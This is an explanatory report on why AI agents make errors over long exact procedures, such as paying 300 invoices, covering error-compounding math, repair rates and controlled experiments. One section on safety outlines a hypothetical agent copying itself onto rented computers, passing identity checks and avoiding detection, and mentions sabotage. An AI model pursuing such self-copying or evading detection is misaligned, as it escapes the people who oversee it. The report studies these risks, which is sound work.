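# How Reliably AI Agents Carry Out Long Exact Procedures, and What That Means for Safety

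## What a long exact procedure is and why its reliability bears on safety

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking a series of actions, usually with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves the word for systems whose actions have visible effects on the outside world, such as writing a file or sending a message, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. The model runs inside ordinary software called a harness, which manages the loop of actions and results, passes commands to the tools, stores notes and retries failed calls. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the agent from its harness, but success rates are nearly always measured for the two together.

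Suppose an agent has to reconcile and pay an accounts department's 300 supplier invoices at the end of the month. For each invoice, it finds the purchase order (what the firm ordered) and the goods receipt (what the warehouse took in) and compares both with the invoice line by line. If all three agree, it posts the invoice to the ledger and pays it; otherwise, it sets the invoice aside with a note of the discrepancy. Accountants call this three-way matching, and *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a collection of tests for agents, includes a version with six invoices and no payments. A run succeeds only if the agent posts exactly the invoices that match and lists exactly the discrepancies in its last report. Some variants of the test are closer to real office work. In one, a goods receipt changes when the warehouse rejects some units, so one more invoice has a discrepancy. In another, the accounting system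 returns "submitted" after the first posting, and the agent has to check the ledger to find out what happened.

An exact procedure is a sequence of steps whose result is wrong if any one step is wrong and stays uncorrected. The order of the steps can matter as much as their content. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of payments run by teams of agents, includes the sequence in its measurement because auditors must be able to trace how a payment was made. An agent that pays the right sum but skips an approval has broken the procedure. How exact a job is also depends on who judges it. For example, a manager might accept one underpaid invoice in 300 where an auditor might not.

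### Steps, accuracy and horizon length

A step is one action or decision in the sequence, and how finely to divide the work is partly a choice. If each invoice takes eight actions, the month's work is 300 steps counted by invoice or 2,400 counted by action. An agent that gets 99.9% of single actions right gets about 99.2% of invoices right, supposing its slips are independent, so an accuracy figure means little without the size of the step. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure a task's length by the minimum number of effective actions it requires. By this measure, a simple job is still a short task when an agent takes fifty actions over it because it keeps failing at one part.

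Step accuracy is the probability that an agent does the next step correctly. As in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a step can count as correct even when earlier steps were wrong. Suppose the agent keeps a running total of its payments and drops a digit at invoice 40. If it adds every later payment correctly, invoices 41 to 300 all count as correct steps, even though the total is wrong at every one of them.

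The task success rate is the share of attempts in which the whole task ends correctly, so the attempt with the dropped digit is a failure. Sinha and colleagues use a stricter measure, task accuracy, in which any mistake fails the attempt, even one that the agent later repairs. They list this strictness as a limitation of their work.

Horizon length is the number of steps at which an agent's task success rate falls to a stated level, often 50%. If half of an agent's attempts are still free of error after 120 invoices, its horizon length at the 50% level is about 120 invoices. A payments office would need a much higher success rate, and at the 99% level the same agent's horizon length would be far shorter. Horizon length is a property of the agent, unlike what Chen and colleagues call the "horizon", which is the number of steps a task requires. A time horizon is the same measure as horizon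 length, but in human working time instead of steps.

### Planning and execution

Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In the accounts department, "match the three documents, post, confirm in the ledger, then pay" is a plan. An agent that decides to pay first and check the receipts afterwards has made a planning error, which flawless execution cannot correct. Wang and colleagues give a worse example from database work, in which an agent moving data to a new system deletes the backup before the transfer has finished.

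Execution errors are duller. The plan is right, the agent has followed it 211 times, and at invoice 212 it reads 1,860 as 1,680.

Flaws in a plan and slips in execution require different checks. A flaw in the plan tends to show up on the first invoice, or the first of its type, and repeats until someone fixes it. A slip in execution can happen at any point, and a supervisor who has checked the first twenty invoices knows almost nothing about where it will occur. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken such slips for an inability to reason. They point out that a model that follows a correct plan for many steps before going wrong evidently had the plan. Planning and execution are harder to separate outside the laboratory. When a goods receipt is corrected, the agent has to plan again halfway through, and where several plans would work, departing from the one it received need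 not be a mistake.

An ordinary program would process invoice 212 exactly as it processed invoice 1, so a program is usually the better choice for any step it can do. Some steps are left to a language model because suppliers send scans and use their own abbreviations, and Sinha and colleagues note that fuzzy work of this kind is hard to turn into a tool. Even with good tools, the agent still has to call the right one every time.

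### Reversible and irreversible mistakes

How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that a reader who spots a chatbot's wrong answer can discard it and nothing outside the conversation has changed, whereas an agent's error remains in files and accounts after the conversation ends.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, which fit the accounts department well. Reading an invoice changes nothing. Creating a draft file is reversible, because the agent can delete the file. An email that wrongly disputes a supplier's bill is compensable, because the agent cannot unsend it but can send a correction. Their example of an irreversible action is a settled payment, which even a better model or planner cannot undo. Some payment systems make transfers final by design. The Federal Reserve describes transfers over Fedwire,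 its service for large and urgent payments, as "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed". The supplier may still choose to send the money back.

Fewer actions are truly reversible than undo buttons suggest. *POLAR* (2026) cites a simple definition from classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions: an action is reversible if some further sequence of actions restores the initial state. That definition is enough for a closed world with nobody else in it. For agents working in a firm, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions. Someone must have saved the full prior state. The person or system responsible for the action must have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log can meet only the first condition. Restoring an earlier state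 can also do damage. For example, restoring yesterday's spreadsheet erases whatever a colleague has added since.

How easily an error can be reversed also depends on when it is caught. A clerk can easily reverse a wrong posting on Monday, but not after the money has gone out on Tuesday. In a long procedure, an early irreversible action also limits the corrections available at every later step, so its harm includes everything that follows from it, as *Designing for Doubt* says.

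### Why a short-task score is a poor guide to a long chain

Suppose a vendor reports that its agent handled 99% of invoices correctly in a test that presented them one at a time. If every invoice carries the same independent risk of error and nobody corrects mistakes, the probabilities multiply, and the agent would get through all 300 invoices without a mistake only about one time in twenty. An agent at 99.9% would do so about three times in four. A test on a hundred single invoices would often fail to distinguish the two agents.

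Those figures rest on assumptions that may not hold, so they can be too low or too high. An agent that checks the ledger after each posting may catch its own mistakes and do better than the multiplication implies. Or its accuracy per step may fall as the work goes on, which a test that starts afresh with every invoice would not detect. Some mistakes also affect later steps. A misread amount affects one payment to one supplier, while a wrong entry in the table of bank details misdirects every later payment to that supplier.

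An average also hides which invoices go wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base their case for measuring reliability separately from capability on this point. Suppose two agents both get 95% of the invoices right. One fails only on credit notes, and fails on all of them, so the manager can give those to a clerk. The other fails on a different fifteen invoices every month. They have the same score, but the manager can plan around only the first agent's errors. An average doesn't distinguish a badly formatted report from a payment to a stranger, either.

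Rabanser and colleagues take their approach from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. They leave harm out of the overall score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% could still have a good average score.

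### Two claims about safety

The first claim is that unreliability limits the harm autonomous AI can do, because harmful projects also need long chains of steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of researchers, discusses "loss of control" scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Such scenarios would probably require agents to carry out complex plans on their own over long periods, and the researchers judged in February 2026 that agents could not yet do so. That judgement was about the agents of the time, but the reasoning applies more generally. An agent that set out to copy itself onto rented computers would have to open an account, get past identity checks, move very large files, start the copy and avoid detection throughout. If it is likely to make a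 mistake at some point, the length of the chain protects people from it.

How much protection this gives depends on how exactly harmful projects must be carried out. An agent that fails one provider's identity check can try another provider. A hundred failed attempts may matter little if one success is enough, whereas the accounts department needs every run to be correct. Detection is harder to recover from, since an alerted operator may shut the whole project down. The relevant length is therefore the number of steps at which a mistake would end the project. That number is hard to estimate because, as the same assessment notes, experts disagree about which capabilities loss of control would require.

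The second claim is that unreliability adds danger, because failures come at unforeseen points in systems that people have begun to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also provides the basis for this argument. Developers often cannot anticipate how a model will fail, and people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts by itself. People are also prone to automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, which is known from aviation and other fields. In the accounts department, for example, the clerk might stop opening individual invoices after three months without errors and read only the summary. If the agent then paid a dozen invoices twice in the fourth month, the summary might look normal, and the money would be gone by the time a supplier mentioned it.

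None of that requires hostile intent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes errors that a model repeats consistently, which look from outside like pursuit of the wrong goal, from errors that vary between attempts. It predicts that failures of the varying kind will resemble industrial accidents. The second claim does assume some competence, since nobody would leave an agent alone with the bank account if it got every other invoice wrong. The worry is an agent that is reliable enough for people to stop checking its work but still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

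Both claims can be true, because the first concerns the chance that a long project is completed and the second concerns the damage done by projects that go wrong. An agent that fails at invoice 212 has already processed 211 invoices, and an attempt at sabotage that fails halfway may still do some of the intended damage. As agents become more reliable, any protection described by the first claim weakens. The danger described by the second could shrink because each run would fail less often, or grow because people would hand over more runs and larger sums with less checking. Both claims could also be false, if harmful projects can tolerate many errors and agents' failures are mostly easy to spot and repair.

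### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show what follows from assumptions about errors, such as that they are independent, but not whether real agents satisfy those assumptions. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. If the experimenter supplies the plan and changes only the length, a fall in accuracy cannot come from bad planning. But such tasks are artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on theirs is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. Some benchmarks lengthen more realistic tasks, as Wang and colleagues do by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks. These are closer to actual work, but the added steps can make a task harder as well as longer.

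Measuring tasks by human working time puts very different jobs on one scale, though an hour of work may contain ten delicate steps or a thousand trivial ones. Running each task several times can show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time and how often it succeeds in all of k attempts (written pass^k), which a single score does not show. Trials of self-checking, voting and external checkers show how much of the error these remedies can remove, at least where a check exists. Reports from use are the only direct evidence of how much harm failures do and whether anyone noticed them in time, but they seldom include the number of successful runs, so they are a weak basis for estimating failure rates. Risk assessments apply all this evidence to the first claim in particular, and they depend on judgement about projects that we hope nobody will ever observe from start to finish.

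## Mathematical models of how errors accumulate

The simplest model of a long procedure is the earlier calculation for 300 invoices in general form. The agent does each step correctly with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and nobody repairs a mistake, so the chance that all t steps are right is p^t. To find the horizon length H at a success level s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

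H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −e, where e = 1 − p is the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/e. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon for any chosen success level.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

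An agent with a step accuracy of 0.999 has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error, but for a 99% chance the job can be no longer than 10 steps. In this model, the 50% horizon is always about 69 times the 99% horizon, however accurate the agent is. To get all 300 invoices right in 99 months out of 100, the accounts department would need an agent that makes one mistake in about 30,000 invoices.

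### Two readings of the same formula

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, began using the formula (1 − e)^n in 2023 to argue that language models are a dead end. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and take everything written so far as input for the next. LeCun's lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) defines e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The formula then gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" without a major redesign, and was still saying so at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land.

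Sinha and colleagues drew the optimistic conclusion from the same algebra that the length of task models can complete could grow exponentially while their scores on short tests barely move. Raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.995 makes little difference on a short test, but it doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. Raising it by another quarter of a percentage point doubles the horizon again.

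These readings are compatible because LeCun fixed the error rate and let the length grow without limit, while Sinha and colleagues let the error rate fall. A defender of LeCun's view, quoted in the online essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* (2023), complained that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat and yet would "merely" double the length. Whether doubling the length is worth the effort depends on how hard it is to halve the error rate, which the formula does not describe.

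Most replies to LeCun dispute his assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The third assumption is the weakest. One commenter on *Contra LeCun* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of a correct final answer can rise as the text gets longer.

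That refutes the claim that error can only accumulate. LeCun's defender also argued that when a model is trained to imitate human writing, its training data contains few examples of its own kind of mistake, so every mistake leaves it working from text less like that data. The defender limited this argument to systems trained purely by imitation. Developers now also train models on their own attempts at tasks, which gives the models some practice at recovering from mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) narrow the argument in another way in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. They say that snowballing errors show only how a model can fail to execute a plan, which leaves open whether it had a good plan.

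### Repair

If a check after each step catches and immediately corrects a share r of the errors, the error rate falls from e to e(1 − r), and the horizon grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Catching 90% of errors makes the horizon ten times as long, so an agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 performs like one with 0.999. Catching 99% makes the horizon a hundred times as long.

This assumes that the check never turns a correct step into a wrong one. If it does so for one correct step in a thousand, the combined error rate is about 0.002 and the 50% horizon falls from 693 steps to about 348.

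A model can also recover from an error at a later step. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which LeCun cites in support, analyzes a calculation that repeats one operation. At each step, a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and a model that has gone wrong returns to the right value with probability at most c. If S is the probability of being right after a given step, the probability after the next is at most (1 − e)S + c(1 − S). Over many steps, this bound approaches c/(c + e).

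Dziri and colleagues assumed that a model gets back on track only by luck, which makes c, the chance of recovery per step, tiny and long-run success close to zero. An agent that looks for its mistakes can have a much higher c. With an error rate of 1%, a recovery chance of 0.01% per step limits long-run success to about 1%, but a recovery chance of 9% allows 90%. LeCun cites the paper's result as grounds for pessimism, but the result depends on the recovery chance, which developers can try to raise. Dziri and colleagues also ran experiments on models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation. When a model got a four-digit by two-digit multiplication right, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. They suspect that the models had memorised the answers, so the correct answers are weak evidence of skill, but they do show that a model can make a wrong step and still give the right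 result.

An error can do permanent damage before it is corrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes this risk in a model where a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In the paper's worked example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% of runs do.

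In that example, repair is five times as likely as permanent failure at each step, so about five errors in six end in repair. The share r in the simpler formula therefore depends on both the check and how long an error stays reversible. If the accounts department held every payment for two days, r would rise without any change to the agent.

Measured values of r vary widely. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents fixed 659 of 1,202 errors without help in tasks on a desktop computer (54.8%) and 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%). In the simple formula, those shares would lengthen the horizon by factors of about 2.2 and 1.5. *SecondChance* (2026) found much lower rates. It starts models at 129 points where an error has already happened, and the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of runs unaided and in 27% with a repair plan. Some of those errors were impossible to fix,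 which lowers the figures. The benchmark also distinguishes correcting an error from recovering completely. In AppWorld, one of its test environments, 40 of the 84 runs that went on to complete the task left the original error in place, which would matter to an auditor even if the task's own success test did not detect it.

Agents also fail to use evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Failed runs over-represent failed repairs, so r for agents in general cannot be estimated from these figures.

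### Steps of unequal importance

The basic model also gives every step the same power to ruin the result. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute this for text. They separate "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and context nearly determine. If an output of n tokens contains k key ones, the chance that it is correct is roughly

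(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. If e_non is negligible, only k matters. Take an output of 10,000 tokens with a 1% risk at each key token. If every token were key, success would be practically impossible. If k grows as the square root of the length, there are 100 key tokens and success is about 37%. If k stops growing at 20, success is about 82%, and it stays there however long the output becomes.

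k has to grow more slowly than n, and there is little evidence that it does. The measurements that Arbuzov and colleagues cite put key tokens at roughly 5% to 10% of text. If that share is constant, the decay is still exponential, only ten to twenty times slower. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their most hopeful case might suit a long essay that rests on a few central claims, but it does not suit the invoices, because each invoice adds an amount and a bank account to get right.

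An agent's actions differ in importance, and *CARL* (2025) trains agents by concentrating on the critical ones. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines an error as decisive if correcting that one action, with earlier actions unchanged and later ones carried out correctly, would have turned failure into success. Misreading an invoice total would usually be decisive, but a clumsy first search for the purchase order would not.

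### Errors that depend on one another

One mistake can make the next more likely. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Differences in difficulty could explain part of that gap, because a file that is hard to edit makes both the first failure and the next more likely. To rule out this explanation, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of a model's earlier steps. Accuracy on later steps fell, an effect called self-conditioning.

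When one mistake makes further mistakes more likely, the chance of a perfect run doesn't change, because a run stops being perfect at the first mistake. But estimates based on the average error rate become too pessimistic. Suppose an agent errs 1% of the time after a correct step and 50% of the time after a wrong one. Over long runs, its average error rate is about 2%, and the basic formula then gives a 50% horizon of 35 steps. The true horizon for error-free work is 69 steps, because the 1% rate applies until the first mistake.

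The damage comes when the agent tries to recover. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that retries a task with its failed attempts still in view. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p0 and each later one with a lower probability p1, the chance of success within K attempts is

p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(K − 1)]

If the first attempt succeeds 50% of the time (p0) and each retry after a failure succeeds 20% of the time (p1), at least one of four attempts succeeds 74% of the time. With four fresh attempts at 50% each, that would rise to 94%. Going back past the visible mistake can help for a similar reason. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), a small model resumed from points where it had been about to make an error. It completed the text correctly 33% of the time when it resumed from exactly those points, and 79% of the time when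 it first stepped back eight tokens.

The error rate may also rise as the chain gets longer. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) assume it grows linearly with the number of steps, which adds a term proportional to the square of the length to the exponent in the formula for success. With a starting error rate of 2% and a rise of 0.1 percentage points per step, roughly their values for the older model GPT-4o, the 50% horizon is 22 steps instead of about 35. At 50 steps, success is about 10%, compared with 37% at a constant error rate. They fitted these values to overall accuracy, not to error rates measured at each step, so something other than a rising error rate could explain the faster decline.

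Errors can also cluster, so that some runs have none and others have many. Suppose the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong on average. If its errors are independent, about one month in twenty is perfect. The average is also 1% if nine months in ten are perfect and the agent gets 10% of invoices wrong in the tenth. That bad month then contains about thirty wrong invoices, compared with three in an ordinary month when errors are independent.

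*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than p^t. Its derivation shows that correlation widens the spread in the number of errors, but wrongly infers from this that the chance of having none is lower. For two steps, the chance that both are right is p² plus the covariance between their errors, so a positive correlation raises it. In the extreme case where all steps fail together or none do, the chance of success stays at p however long the task is. If long tasks fail more often than p^t predicts, a rising error rate is a more likely explanation.

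Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model and note that actual runs often end either well or very badly. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and those runs rarely recovered.

### What data could refute each model

| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
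|---|---|---|
| Constant, independent errors | The logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line with length, and the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon | A curved line, or a step accuracy that changes with length |
| Immediate repair | Removing the check shortens the horizon by the factor that its catch rate implies | Much the same horizon with and without the check |
| Unequal steps | Extra routine steps cost little, and supplying the right answer at a few key steps prevents most failures | Routine steps that cost as much as key ones |
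| Errors that cause errors | A planted mistake raises the error rate afterwards | No change after a planted mistake |
| Clustered errors | The number of mistakes varies between runs more than chance allows | Mistakes spread across runs as chance would spread them |

Success rates at different task lengths are often not enough to tell these models apart. The basic model assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can look exactly like a falling hazard. The hard tasks fail early, so the remaining tasks are increasingly the easy ones, and the group's failure rate drops even though no single task's hazard does. This affects the half-life and Weibull curves that researchers fit to human working time. Running each task repeatedly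 can help separate the two explanations because it shows how much tasks differ.

Predicting performance on long tasks from short ones assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao also tested this assumption, using a chain of small sums in which the 48-step version began with exactly the 24 steps of the short version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the chain went from 48 steps to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause. For these models, a step accuracy measured on the short version would have been too high for the long one from its first steps, even with the right formula for how errors add up.

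## Controlled experiments that supply the plan and vary only the length

The mathematical models differ mainly in their assumptions about whether step accuracy stays constant and whether one mistake makes the next more likely. Experimenters can test both assumptions directly with a task that requires no planning and varies only in length. Sinha and colleagues built such a task from simple addition in work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

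### A running sum

The model first receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it receives one or more of these words, looks up their values, adds them to its running total and replies with the new total. The words are the plan, so the model never has to decide what to do next. The first two rows below come from a sample run with two words per turn, and the third continues it with two more words from the same dictionary.

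| Turn | Words | Values | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, coach | 88, −31 | 57 |
| 2 | doubt, cable | −64, −32 | −39 |
| 3 | could, fault | 25, −19 | −33 |

A model that replies −49 at turn 2 and −43 at turn 3 has made one wrong step, not two.

In the main experiment, each turn named one word and the model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. Sinha and colleagues ran it 100 times on each model from two open families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models stayed accurate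 for more turns than smaller ones with nearly the same first-turn scores.

Models stayed close to perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Some failures were formatting errors, which a payments system would also reject but which are different from losing track of the total. Roughly a tenth of replies broke the required format, and Qwen3-8B broke it more often because it wrote its working in the space reserved for the answer.

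### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, possibly because the model had more text in view or because that text contained more of its own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies are correct, any decline since turn 1 must come from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises comes from the errors, because the length stays the same.

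Both causes turned out to be real. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, but this decline was smaller in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. The other effect, self-conditioning, also occurred in the large models. They did worse the more errors the history contained, and sensitivity to errors seemed to grow with size. The suggested explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the likeliest way, and a record full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

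Reasoning before answering did remove the effect in the Qwen3 models tested, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results over likely-sounding continuations. The set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn more or less afresh. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to work step by step still got worse when errors were planted in their written working.

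Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped models that did not reason. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the last total. But an accounts agent that could see only its last few invoices would miss a duplicate from the week before. In puzzles with long chains of simple steps, *LEAD* (2026) found that giving the model each step in isolation improved reliability more than just shortening the context.

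Reasoning may not always protect a model from errors in its context, however. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving the problem themselves. On ten hard competition problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% to 41% with one wrong solution and to 30% with two. The strongest models lost little accuracy. With two wrong solutions, GPT-5 fell from 89% to 86% and Gemini 3 Pro from 99% to 95%. The open models' accuracy usually dropped even when they were told that the solution was wrong. In the running sum, the planted errors were in earlier turns, and the reasoning models seem to have ignored them. A failed attempt at the current step is probably harder to ignore, and an agent that retries a step has such an attempt in its context.

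A planted error can also do harm without causing new ones, because the model may carry it forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records, one at a time and without reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, add two numbers, copy out some text, and flag the record code if it had seen it before. It never lost count in 8,000 steps. When Serval then raised one count in the history by ten, the model carried on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each new record, the model's count was right again within two steps in all 20 runs.

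Going from a false 110 to 111 is a correct step by the definition used for the running sum, so the fault is a failure to repair the count rather than self-conditioning. An agent can have this fault while its step accuracy looks perfect. Adding a block of irrelevant prose before each record made the model lose count in all 20 runs, and so did adding a list of the codes it had already seen, which was meant to help.

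The same ledger shows how hard it is to vary only the length. Errors in flagging duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, but the model missed recent repeats no more often. The extra errors came from repeats of records 150 or more steps back, which can only occur late in a run, and from false alarms, which grew more common as old codes piled up. The later steps were harder, so the rising error rate does not necessarily mean the model got worse at the same job.

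### Longer sums in a single turn

Sinha and colleagues (2025) also tested how many words a model could add up at once. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six. For models that reason, the researchers searched for the largest number of words the model could add with at least 80% of answers correct.

| Model | Words summed in one turn at 80% success |
|---|---|
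| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Each figure comes from 20 to 50 runs, which is too few to make much of the gap between 432 and 384, but the gap between 2,176 and 120 is far too large to be chance. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply a step accuracy of about 99.99%. Under the same assumptions, it could handle only about 98 words at a 99% success rate.

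Newer models still lose accuracy with length on other tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes that play out in several stages. GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code harness, scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage scenes as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in a different harness, Codex CLI. Scenes with more stages are more complicated as well as longer, so these results are weaker evidence about execution than those from the running-sum task.

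*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) offers a closer parallel to an exact procedure. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a short fingerprint of a piece of text, through 196 tool calls in a fixed order. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call, and any wrong digit would ruin the result. With the more successful of two hosting providers, 21 of the 34 runs that finished were correct, or 62%. Another 71 runs never finished. The researchers broke off some of those during development, but if all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20%. Pai and Xian, who work for the tool company LeanMCP, present the result as proof that a model can drive such a procedure by itself. The correct runs show that it can, but neither success rate is high enough for an office to rely on.

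The failures followed a pattern. Seven of the longer runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of 64, and all seven failed. Independent slips would hardly ever fall in the same place so often. The success rate also fell sharply when the hosting software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, whereas the Qwen3 models had computed the running sum without their earlier reasoning. What an agent should keep in its context apparently depends on the model and the task.

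### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The best-known claim that models fail at long exact procedures comes from tests on the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, for the complete list of moves. An attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Giving the models the algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that there was a fundamental limit to how such models reason.

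The drop in accuracy looks sudden partly because the results are counted in disks instead of moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant accuracy of 99.5% per move would solve five disks 86% of the time, seven disks 53%, eight disks 28%, nine disks 8% and ten disks less than 1%.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to the limit on how much a model can write. At about ten tokens per move, however, Lawsen's corrected calculation shows that a budget of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550. Lawsen's fallback explanation was that models choose to stop early, and one had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list, but Shojaee and colleagues replied that the lists contained wrong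 moves. These appeared around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and typically within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at about eight disks and above. They ran only ten trials per setting, and their method adds a difficulty because the model has to work out its place in the solution each time. Even so, the output limit does not explain a collapse at eight disks. It would have mattered for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks from their revised paper.

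Unlucky random choices are not the main cause of the collapse, although language models normally choose each token partly by chance and an unlucky choice becomes likely over thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks with the randomness switched off, and it did slightly better with the randomness on, solving 18% of eight-disk puzzles. Small errors could still be building up, because a model can make wrong choices without any randomness.

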